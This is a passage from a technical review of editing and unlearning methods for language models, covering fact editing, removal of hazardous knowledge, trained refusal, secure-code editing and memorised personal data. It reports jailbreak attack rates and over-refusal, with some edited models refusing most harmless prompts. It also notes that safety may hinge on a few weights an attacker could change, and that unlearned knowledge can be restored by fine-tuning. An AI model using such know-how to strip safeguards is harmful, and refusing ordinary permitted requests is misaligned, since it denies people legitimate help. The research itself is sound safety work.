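where C₀ is the average covariance of the old keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old knowledge better and fits the new facts less closely. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force any new fact to fit exactly.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds a residual-stream vector after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to close one-sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target. After recomputing the activations, it edits layer 4 to close one-fifth of the remaining gap, and continues this way until layer 8 closes the rest. Each layer contributes a roughly equal share, so no single matrix has to change much.

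After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the correct new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME, which the researchers applied 10,000 times in a row. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME.

### Protecting old answers with a projection

ROME and MEMIT both accept some error on old keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead allow only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of preserved keys, K₀. They multiply the update by a projection matrix P, built so that PK₀ = 0. The output for every preserved key then stays the same:

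(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The projection P is built from the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures how large the preserved keys' components are in that direction. The eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space. If they are the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ.

Suppose (1, 0, 1) is the only preserved key in the toy layer. Neuron 2 is inactive for that key, so changing its value vector can't affect the key's output. Adding (−1.5, 1.5) to that vector alone changes the France prompt's output to the desired (3, 5) and leaves the other prompt's at (3, 1). Opposite changes to the value vectors of neurons 1 and 3 would also cancel out for the preserved key. AlphaEdit searches all such combinations for one that fits the new facts without becoming too large.

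In a real model the protection is approximate. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 as zero. They also estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which stand in for everything the model should keep. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with their method, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the model's score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

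Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for only 49% of edited facts, which is about chance. The method also failed on Gemma 2 2B, where the figure was 45% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a step in Gemma that rescales the MLP layer's output, which the formula doesn't account for.

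A developer can also combine a formula with a choice of neurons. Liu and colleagues compute an update as AlphaEdit does, but apply it only to neurons that score highly on the facts being edited. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave 94% of the new answers correctly with their method and 32% with AlphaEdit. But Fang and colleagues reported 94% for AlphaEdit on the same benchmark. They edited facts in batches of 100 and may have used a different version of the model, so the advantage of updating only the chosen neurons probably depends on the setup.

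### Training only the chosen weights

Formulas like these need a definite new output for each key. Refusing harmful requests or forgetting a subject has no such target, so developers usually train the model with gradients and restrict the training to an editable set. For each weight w with gradient g, the masked update is

new w = w − η × M × g

where η is the learning rate, and M is 1 for weights in the editable set and 0 for all others. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.2, an editable weight of 0.5 becomes 0.48 and a frozen one stays at 0.5. Frozen weights still take part in every calculation. Some optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, and a developer has to turn that off or mask it too.

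Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, used this kind of training to edit facts by changing only about 20 value vectors. Their method, FiNE, addresses a weakness in ROME, whose key comes from the subject's name alone, so the new output tends to appear whenever the name does, whatever the question. When they used ROME to change the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in Llama 2, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic. After the same edit with FiNE, it still gave Seattle.

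FiNE scores each neuron by how strongly it promotes the old answer, using the quantity m(e · v) from vocabulary projection. For each token of the old answer, it selects the top-scoring neurons, excluding the last few layers because edits there made the model's text repetitive. It then trains an addition to each selected neuron's value vector to make the new answer likely, with penalties for changing other predictions and for repeating the answer.

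On Llama 3 8B, every FiNE edit succeeded, and the model kept 90.5% of its answers about other attributes of the same subject, compared with 41.9% for ROME and 39.5% for MEMIT. When Pan and colleagues instead trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons, every edit still succeeded and the model kept 84.1% of those answers, so most of the improvement seems to come from how little FiNE changes, at least in this model. Choosing the right neurons helped more when the question used another name for the subject, where accuracy was 89.6% with the selected neurons and 79.0% with random ones. In GPT-J, random neurons also lowered the success rate of the edits from 99.8% to 85.6%.

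Editing the neurons that FiNE selects may also change the model's answers about other people. To change the model's answer about an Indian actor's citizenship, FiNE selected neurons whose value vectors promote words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "India". These neurons could easily help the model answer questions about other Indians too. The benchmark would barely detect this, because fewer than 1% of its prompts that test for unintended changes involve a different subject.

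### What to train for when the aim is forgetting

A mask limits which parameters can change during training, while the objective defines what the change should achieve. The most direct unlearning objective is gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set. Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, gradient ascent keeps changing the weights even after an answer has become a thousand times less likely, and continued training can severely damage the model.

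Gradient difference adds a second term that keeps the loss on the retain set low:

loss = −(loss on forget set) + c × (loss on retain set)

The constant c sets how much the retain set counts. This slows the damage, but the first term still has no limit.

*Negative Preference Optimization* addresses that problem. Preference training normally uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the rejected ones. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss for that answer, known as the NPO loss, is

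loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to its loss, which can't fall below zero. NPO multiplies each answer's gradient from gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start r is 1, so the gradient is the same as in gradient ascent. With β at 0.9, the setting in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the multiplier is about 0.03 for an answer that has fallen to 1% of its original probability. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

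NPO measures progress from each answer's starting probability, even if the model was never likely to give that answer. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) identifies this as a bias and proposes SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) writes its loss as

loss = −(2/β) × log sigmoid(−β × ℓ − margin)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, and the margin is a constant that shifts the point at which the push fades. With β at 1 and no margin, SimNPO initially pushes about five times as hard on an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 90% as on one of the same length at 10%. NPO would push equally hard on both. Developers can add the retain-set term to either loss.

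None of these objectives guarantees that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed gradient-based unlearning methods, including some that limit which weights can change, and found that none produced a model matching one retrained without the data to be forgotten.

### What counts as few parameters?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also trains few numbers, but it can change every entry in a weight matrix. It freezes the original matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts it trains. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Together they hold 65,536 values, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. LoRA has no step for locating the behaviour in the model. Developers commonly add it to the same types of matrix in every layer, whatever they want to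 teach the model, although they could restrict it to modules found by localisation.

The matrix of value vectors in one layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 58.7 million. A rank-one edit can change all of them, but 18,432 numbers (4,096 + 14,336) are enough to describe the edit.

| Update | Weights it can alter | Numbers that define the change |
|---|---|---|
| ROME edit of the 4,096 × 14,336 matrix | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
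| One value vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| FiNE edit with 20 value vectors | 81,920 | 81,920 |
| Mask over 1% of the 4,096 × 14,336 matrix | About 587,000 | About 587,000, plus their positions |
| Rank-8 LoRA on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16.8 million | 65,536 |

A ROME edit is smaller than a FiNE edit by the count in the last column, but about 700 times larger by the count in the middle column. Neither count predicts how much the model's behaviour will change, as the ten general neurons in Llama 2 showed. Pan and colleagues also tested LoRA, which made every edit succeed in both Llama models. But Llama 2 kept 73.5% of its answers about the subject's other attributes, while Llama 3 kept only 17.5%.

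### From causal tests to a masked update

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) combines localisation and restricted training in a pipeline called LOCUS. Das and Roy used it to remove hazardous knowledge from three models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They treated biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as separate targets, and their main measure was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in those subjects.

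1. **Choose modules.** They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap activations in both directions. A module scores highly if the harmless activation weakens the model's preference for the correct hazardous answer, and if the hazardous activation strengthens it in the harmless run. They test layers first, then the attention and MLP halves of the best layers, then individual weight matrices, keeping the top 20% each time.
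2. **Choose weights.** Within the selected matrices, they rank weights by |weight × gradient| and put the top 1% in the editable set.
3. **Remove directions.** They find the directions in each matrix's input that best separate hazardous from harmless questions, take out any overlap with directions that ordinary text uses, and weaken the matrix's response to what is left.
4. **Train with the mask.** For 100 steps they train the model to forget. At each step they remove the part of the gradient that would most affect performance on retain data, and then apply the mask.

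The 1% figure applies only to the last step of LOCUS. An earlier step removes directions without a mask and can alter every entry in the selected matrices, so the whole method changes far more than 1% of their weights.

The order of operations in the last step also weakens the protection of retain data. Suppose two weights have a forget gradient of (3, 1), and retain data are sensitive to the direction (1, 1). Removing the gradient's component along that direction leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. If the mask then freezes the second weight, the update becomes (1, 0), which again points partly along (1, 1). Das and Roy measured this leftover alignment on a scale from 0 to 1 and found averages of about 0.03, so the problem was small in their models.

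LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%, where guessing would give 25%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on five general benchmarks. Gradient ascent on all the weights reached a similar 39.8% on WMDP but kept only 87.4% of general performance, and gradient difference reached 41.3% and kept 91.2%. The size of LOCUS's advantage over gradient ascent is uncertain, though LOCUS kept more general performance on either of two figures. Das and Roy's formula for general performance, applied to the benchmark scores they list, reproduces the 95.8% for LOCUS but gives about 79% for gradient ascent rather than the reported 87.4%.

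The forgetting was also fairly selective. The version trained to forget biology fell from 64.8% to 37.8% on the biology questions but lost less than one percentage point on cybersecurity and chemistry.

To test whether localisation contributed to this, Das and Roy applied the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen modules. When they changed few modules, WMDP accuracy generally fell further with the localised ones. The difference shrank as they changed more modules, partly because a larger random selection is more likely to include the relevant ones. This supports the choice of modules, but it doesn't test whether the 1% of weights changed inside them were the right ones. In a separate series of runs, increasing that share to 5% caused little extra forgetting. WMDP accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.8%, while general performance fell from 96.1% to 91.8%.

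Much of the knowledge was still recoverable. After 100 steps of LoRA training on 100 biology questions, the score of the model that had unlearned biology rose from 37.8% to 58.4%. The gradient-ascent model's score rose to 64.5%, almost back to the original.

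## Can editing a few parameters make a model more secure?

LOCUS is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. A developer can instead train the model to refuse requests for that knowledge, or to avoid vulnerabilities when it writes code. Researchers judge these edits by how the model behaves across many prompts, including harmless ones it should still answer.

### Training refusal into selected neurons

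Behrouzi and colleagues designed NeST for a company that hosts a model on its own servers. The company can change the weights, while attackers can only send prompts and read the replies. The attackers may know roughly how NeST works. The method isn't meant to stop someone who can change their own copy of the weights.

NeST has four steps:

1. Use a linear probe in each layer to select neurons that signal a harmful prompt, keeping those with coefficients more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.
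2. Group the selected neurons in each layer by how they respond to harmful and harmless prompts. A standard clustering score sets the number of groups, and if no grouping is clear enough, all of the layer's selected neurons form one group.
3. Freeze the model and train one update vector per group, using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless questions paired with helpful answers.
4. Add each group's vector to the weights of every neuron in the group. The result is an ordinary model that runs as fast as before.

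The updates change the neurons' keys but not their value vectors. In a gated MLP layer, each neuron has two keys, one in the gate matrix and one in the up-projection matrix, and NeST scores and updates them separately.

Suppose two neurons in the same group have keys (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.5), and training produces the update (0.1, −0.3). Adding it to both keys gives (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2), so training two numbers changes four weights. In the ten text models that Behrouzi and colleagues tested, NeST trained about 0.4 million numbers on average but changed 5.3 million weights, less than 0.1% of the total. A variant that gave every selected neuron its own update trained all 5.3 million.

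The training set had 20,000 examples, half of them plain harmful requests. It contained no jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 jailbreaks. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model rated the reply unsafe and the reply contained no explicit refusal. They later repeated the scoring with a second judge.

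| Method | Numbers trained (average) | Successful attacks, Qwen3Guard as judge | Successful attacks, Llama Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning beyond the original | 0 | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Training all weights | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |

Training all the weights on the same examples worked about as well as NeST, so the low attack rate doesn't depend on confining the changes to these neurons. But NeST trains far fewer parameters. Its advantage over LoRA is less certain, because it shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to half a point when the judge changes.

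The models lost some general ability. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but these came from the same collection as the harmless training examples and were reasoning questions, which seldom sound dangerous. Harmless prompts that do sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", would be a harder test.

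Behrouzi and colleagues also used NeST on ten models that other developers had fine-tuned for tasks such as medical advice and programming. Such fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and jailbreaks succeeded against these models 53.8% of the time. The researchers kept the neurons and groups they had found in each original model and trained only new update vectors, which reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0.8%. A company that maintains many versions of one model would therefore have to search for neurons only once.

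### The missing comparison with random neurons

Behrouzi and colleagues didn't compare NeST with training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Their results therefore show that a small update can be enough to teach refusal, but not that it has to be made to the neurons NeST selects. The FiNE experiments on Llama 3 8B showed that random neurons can be enough for factual edits.

SN-Tune is the closest thing to a comparison. It selects neurons by measuring the effect of disabling them. Jailbreaks succeeded against SN-Tune's models 50.4% of the time, more often than against the original models. However, SN-Tune also trains its neurons differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the selection alone.

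The main evidence for NeST's neuron selection is that it is repeatable. When the researchers retrained the probe from a different random starting point, 76.8% of the neurons selected in either run appeared in both. When they used a different set of harmful prompts, the figure was 90.2%. Loosening the selection threshold to two standard deviations lowered the attack rate to 0.54%, and tightening it to four raised the rate to 3.7%. But a looser threshold selects more neurons, and training more neurons would probably help even if the selection were poor, so this result doesn't settle whether the selection is good either.

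### Why a stable ranking can be wrong

Repeatability is weak evidence. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of ranking parts of a model by importance. It uses "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that produce one of the matrix's outputs. Setting a row of the gate matrix or the up-projection to zero switches off one MLP neuron. The paper also ranks rows in the attention matrices and in the MLP's output matrix.

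Three of the seven rankings use attribution. One uses integrated gradients, and another uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from an output and divides credit for it among the components that contributed. The third averages the ranks from these two. Of the other four rankings, one is random, and the others use the size of the weights, the size of the weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs (a method called Wanda), or the average activation.

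The first test was simple. Eswar and colleagues set the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important to zero, then measured how badly the model predicted ordinary text. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model seems to be choosing between. They also checked how much each ranking changed when they calculated it from 8 text samples instead of 128. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are removed, the results were:

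| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 versus 128 samples | Perplexity after removing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Combined attribution | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

A method can give consistent results while measuring something irrelevant. The two most stable methods ruined the model. Wanda's scores come mostly from the weights, which don't depend on the text the researchers use, so its ranking hardly changes from one text to another. But a row with small weights can still be essential. In Qwen3-8B, removing the rows Wanda ranked lowest did more damage than removing the ones it ranked highest.

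The audit shows that stability across random seeds and datasets can't establish that NeST selects the right neurons. NeST's probe was not among the seven methods audited, so the results are not evidence that NeST selects the wrong ones.

### Installing refusal by removing rows

Eswar and colleagues then tested whether they could use the rankings to find rows specific to refusal. They used pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, covering hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for words that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with its scores for words that open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". They used attribution to estimate how much each row pushed the model towards helping. They looked for rows that did this more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and lowered the scores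 of rows that mattered for ordinary text. They then set the highest-scoring rows to zero, without any training.

With each of the three attribution methods, the edited Llama-3.1-8B refused 82% to 95% of harmful hate and crime prompts and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones. The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts. Ranking by average activation again failed badly, lowering that rate to 12.4%. The attribution figures are somewhat optimistic, because each method's reported result comes from whichever of 36 combinations of settings produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts and perplexity within set limits.

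Attribution might have found the right layers but not the right rows within them. To check this, Eswar and colleagues compared the rows LRP selected with random sets that had the same number of rows in each layer. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, with results for random rows averaged over three sets.

| Area | Share of rows removed | LRP's rows | Random rows from the same layers |
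|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical advice | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

NeST lacks this comparison, in which the rows chosen by LRP do clearly better in every area. However, the comparison covers only one model and one attribution method. The medical and legal results also have little practical value, because removing 10% of the rows damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on school mathematics fell to zero.

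Even the better edits had large side effects. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the model refused 30% before editing and between 57% and 88% afterwards. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. The low refusal rate on matched harmless prompts did not reveal either problem, which is a reason to treat NeST's 0.9% with caution.

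### Many sets of rows can do the same job

Editing the rows chosen by integrated gradients or by LRP produced refusal, but the two methods mostly chose different rows. Only 3% to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. LRP's rows overlapped with random ones by about 0.5%.

Two methods can remove different rows and both make a model refuse harmful requests. In an invented example, a model has 1,000 rows, and ten of them each add 1 to its score for helping with a harmful request. The model refuses if that score falls below 6.5. Removing any four of the ten lowers the score to 6, so the model refuses. There are 210 such sets of four, and many pairs of them share no rows. Four rows picked at random from the whole model would almost always miss the ten and change nothing.

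Removing the selected rows is enough to make the model refuse, and the selection works better than chance. But removing another set of rows has the same effect, so the selected rows aren't the unique location of refusal or of the tendency to comply. A single successful edit is enough for a developer who wants a working edit, but it doesn't show a researcher how the model decides to refuse, because it identifies only one of many possible sets.

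The best method also depended on the model. Integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two methods were about even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A developer would have to repeat the test on each new model.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of LRP's top rows were in the gate matrices and up-projections. This is weaker evidence of where refusal is located than it seems. Those matrices contain two-thirds of all the candidate rows, so a random selection would have come fairly close.

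### How strong should an edit be?

A developer who wants more refusals can change more weights, but the model may then refuse harmless requests. *NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different study with a first author called Pan introduced FiNE) demonstrated this with DINM, an editing method that makes a model safer by changing weights in one layer. The researchers varied how much of the layer DINM could change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took harmful prompts from SafeEdit, a benchmark that pairs harmful questions with text designed to get past a model's refusals, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

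| Share of the layer changed | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2% | 64.4% |
| 5% | 42.7% | 4% | 62.0% |
| 10% | 82.5% | 42% | 59.6% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 86% | 60.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |

At 20%, the model refused almost everything, yet its MMLU accuracy was only about four points below normal. It would have scored highly on an evaluation that measured only resistance to attacks and general knowledge, despite being useless.

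NeuronTune tries to avoid the problem by treating neurons that affect safe replies to disguised harmful questions differently from those that affect useful replies to harmless ones. It identifies both groups, then learns how far to scale each neuron's activation up or down. With it, the same model refused 49.7% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones, slightly better on both counts than DINM at 5%. Without the step that chooses neurons, the model refused only 8.5% of the harmful prompts, so the choice seems to matter when scaling is the only permitted change.

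The trade-off between safety and usefulness remained, however. Using 2,000 safety neurons instead of 500, while keeping 500 usefulness neurons, raised refusals of harmful prompts from 41.3% to 83.7%. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 1% to 7%, and the text became less varied. Between 64 and 104 neurons, depending on the settings, counted as both safety and usefulness neurons. Strengthening safety through those neurons can directly reduce usefulness.

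### Choosing individual weights

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score individual weights instead of neurons or rows:

score = |σ × safety gradient|

A judge model estimates the probability that a reply to a harmful prompt is safe, and the safety gradient is the rate at which this probability changes with the weight. σ is a standard deviation calculated from the model's own weights, and is used to estimate how far training is likely to move the weight. The more common score, |weight × gradient|, uses the size of the weight instead of σ. Suppose a weight is 0.001, its gradient is 5 and σ is 0.02. The common score is 0.005, while Qi and colleagues' score is 0.1. Their score can therefore identify a weight that is close to zero now but would have a large effect if training moved it.

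Qi and colleagues took models that had received no safety training and trained the top 1% of their weights for 100 steps on examples of safe replies. In Llama 3 8B, the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 32.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 9.1% and 35.0% for what appears to be the same comparison, but the gap is large either way. Training a random 5% still left the attack rate above 20%, compared with about 6% for the selected weights.

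This is better evidence for choosing weights carefully than NeST provides. However, the random weights came from the whole model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from choosing the right layers and how much from choosing the right weights within them. Part of the gap may also reflect speed, because the score favours weights that change safety quickly, and random weights might catch up if trained for more than 100 steps.

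Qi and colleagues also used the score to choose which weights to leave unchanged. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on news classification, medical questions and mathematics, changing only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. Training on news this way raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 15.0% to 15.8%, while training a random 10% of weights raised it to 25.4%. Accuracy on the news task was about 90% in both cases, so protecting the safety weights did not reduce it. On a second set of attacks, training the lowest-scoring weights raised success rates slightly more, by up to two percentage points across the models and tasks.

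Qi and colleagues found that the location of the highest-scoring weights depended on the type of model. In dense models, where every token passes through all the weights of each layer, many of these weights were in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. (These aren't the value vectors of MLP neurons.) Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in many layers with several, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In these models, the scores were highest in the experts of the late layers. A developer therefore can't assume that a location found in one type of model will apply to the other.

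If a model's safety depends largely on a small set of weights, anyone who can edit the model could weaken its safety by changing only those weights.

### Teaching a model to write safer code

Insecure code poses a different problem. The model should still do what the programmer asked, but without the vulnerability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, tested whether editing can achieve this in six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. (Their study is separate from the weight-patching one, whose authors have the same first two surnames.)

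The researchers used 710 pairs of functions in Python and C or C++, each pairing a vulnerable version with its repaired version. The pairs covered nine types of weakness, including database commands that an attacker can alter and writing past the end of a block of memory. For each pair, the researchers gave the model the code leading up to the repair and edited the model to continue with the first 50 tokens of the safe version.

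They compared three editing methods:

- DINM uses gradients to choose neurons in one layer near the end of the model and trains them.
- UltraEdit calculates a change to one weight matrix in the second-to-last layer with a formula. It takes less than two minutes.
- DEFER\* leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the edits in an added module. A router decides for each token whether to use it.

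They also tested CoSec, which uses a smaller model to steer each choice of token towards safer code, rather than editing the main model. This makes generation slower.

For each method, the models completed 24 prompts involving the nine weakness types used in editing and 29 involving 17 other types. The program CodeQL then searched the completions for vulnerabilities without running them. The security ratio is the share of distinct, valid completions in which CodeQL found none. The researchers checked whether the models could still program using HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks with automatic tests. The table shows averages over the six models. Its HumanEval column gives the share of solutions that passed the tests when the models generated text with little randomness.

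| Method | Security ratio, seen types | Security ratio, unseen types | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.6% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| DINM | 78.1% | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| UltraEdit | 75.0% | 58.5% | 41.8% |
| DEFER\* | 70.2% | 53.2% | 39.3% |
| CoSec | 71.2% | 57.5% | 38.2% |

Sun and colleagues say that editing often improves security by 15% to 25%, but only 11 of the 54 combinations of editing method, model and level of randomness in their results reach 15%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60% to 72% counts as 20%. The average gain was 11.3% for DINM and 6.5% for UltraEdit. The figures for individual models are also imprecise because there were so few prompts. For example, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B had a security ratio of 68.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44.0% to 93.2%.

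The improvement carried over only partly to new types of weakness. DINM gained 7.5 percentage points on seen types and 3.5 on unseen ones. UltraEdit's average gain on unseen types came entirely from two models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGen, while the other four barely changed or got slightly worse. CodeGen's improvement is doubtful. At the highest randomness setting, its security ratio on unseen types rose from 54.9% to 78.9%, but its HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. The security ratio doesn't measure whether code does what the programmer asked, so a model can improve its ratio by writing code that does very little.

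With DINM, editing on more pairs made Llama-3.2-3B more secure but worse at writing code. Using all 710 pairs instead of 50 raised its security ratio from 63.1% to 70.6% but cut its HumanEval score from 23.1% to 12.8%. With UltraEdit, the extra pairs raised the security ratio from 62.5% to 70.8% and left the HumanEval score at about 27%.

CodeQL agreed with manual inspection in 37 of 40 cases. In one of the other three, it reported an overflow that couldn't happen, and in the other two it missed a real weakness.

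### Repairing the damage

To restore programming ability, Sun and colleagues developed a method they call SafeEdit. It has nothing to do with the benchmark of harmful questions that Pan and colleagues used. It takes a model that UltraEdit has already changed and trains it on general programming exercises, with a penalty for moving the edited weights:

loss = programming loss + μ × (distance of the edited weights from their values after editing)²

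With μ at 0.001, the penalty makes the new training less likely to undo the security edit. Reducing μ to 0.0001 lowered the security ratio of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 85.8% to 80.5%, so the penalty seems to protect the edit.

Compared with UltraEdit at a medium level of randomness, SafeEdit raised HumanEval scores by an average of 13.7 percentage points across eight models and lowered the security ratio by only 0.3 points. The change in security ratio varied widely between models. It fell from 78.3% to 69.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, almost back to the unedited model's 68.8%, but rose from 70.0% to 77.2% in Llama-3.2-3B.

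CodeGuard+, a newer benchmark, is a better test because it counts code only if it is both secure and correct. It covers 34 types of weakness and checks for them with a second program as well as CodeQL. All eight models did better on it with SafeEdit than without editing. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, improved from 45.9% to 52.9%.

Some of that improvement may come from the programming exercises alone. SafeEdit's models often scored higher on HumanEval than the unedited ones, which repairing damage alone can't explain. To measure what the security edit contributes, researchers would need to give the unedited models the same exercises. Although SafeEdit was the most successful method in the study, it updates every weight in the model rather than just a few, while holding the edited ones near their new values. For Llama-3.1-8B it took about seven hours, compared with 95 seconds for UltraEdit.

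### Where the code edit goes

Sun and colleagues also tried editing different layers and matrices. UltraEdit and DINM both damaged programming ability more when they changed layer 10 than when they changed a layer near the end, and DINM almost destroyed it. Changing an earlier layer can disrupt more of the model's computation. Editing layer 10 also didn't reliably improve security. UltraEdit made CodeGen's code more secure when applied there, but DINM sometimes made Llama-3.1-8B's code less secure.

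Within a layer, UltraEdit normally changes the up-projection, one of the two matrices that NeST updates. Changing the gate matrix instead gave a worse balance between security and correctness. Changing the down-projection, the matrix of value vectors that ROME edits, was the worst choice and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval score from 38.9% to 20.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that changes to the down-projection directly corrupt the information passed to later layers, while changes to the up-projection affect it less directly.

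These results show that the position of an edit matters, but they don't show that it helps to find which parameters cause a model's insecure behaviour. UltraEdit balanced security and correctness best of the three editing methods, and it always edits the same layer without searching for a location. DINM does select which neurons to edit, but Sun and colleagues didn't compare them with random neurons from the same layer.

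## Can memorised personal data be located and removed?

Most of the methods researchers have tried for removing memorised personal data suppress a whole type of output, such as people's names, rather than one person's record, even though removing a single phone number from a model ought to be easier than teaching it to refuse or to write secure code.

### How models memorise and leak personal data

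Training a language model raises the probability it gives to each next token in the training text. General patterns help it predict most tokens, but no pattern predicts the last four digits of a phone number, so the model can only learn those digits by memorising them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines factors that affect how much a model memorises, including how often the personal data is repeated, model size and prompt length.

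Most of the experiments below fine-tune a model on personal data first, so the researchers know what it was trained on. But *Hubble* (2025) points out that memorisation develops differently in fine-tuning and in the original training, so the results may not apply to an address that a model memorised from the web.

Researchers measure leakage in several ways:

- **Extraction rate** is the share of private items that an attacker recovers by prompting the model or by sampling large amounts of text from it.
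- **Exact memorisation** means that the model, given the original text up to the private item, continues it word for word. Memorisation accuracy is a softer version that counts the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.
- **Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** takes 1 divided by the rank of each correct token among the model's predictions, then averages the results. If the two tokens of a name rank first and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.
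- **Exposure** measures how highly the model ranks the true value among all possible ones:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true PIN first, the PIN's exposure is 13.3. If the model ranks it hundredth, the exposure is 6.6. Random ranking gives an average exposure of about 1.4. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

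Many email addresses consist of a person's name and a common domain, so a model could guess Dana Whitlock's address without having seen it. Because a correct guess isn't always a leak, a good test compares the model with one that wasn't trained on the data.

Researchers can test an edit on people whose data they didn't use to design it, to see whether it has removed one record or suppressed a whole type of output. If the model stops giving the targeted person's phone number but still gives other people's, the edit has removed that person's record. If the model stops giving phone numbers in general, the edit may protect many people at once, but it would also stop a customer-service model from giving out its own helpline number.

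### Privacy neurons

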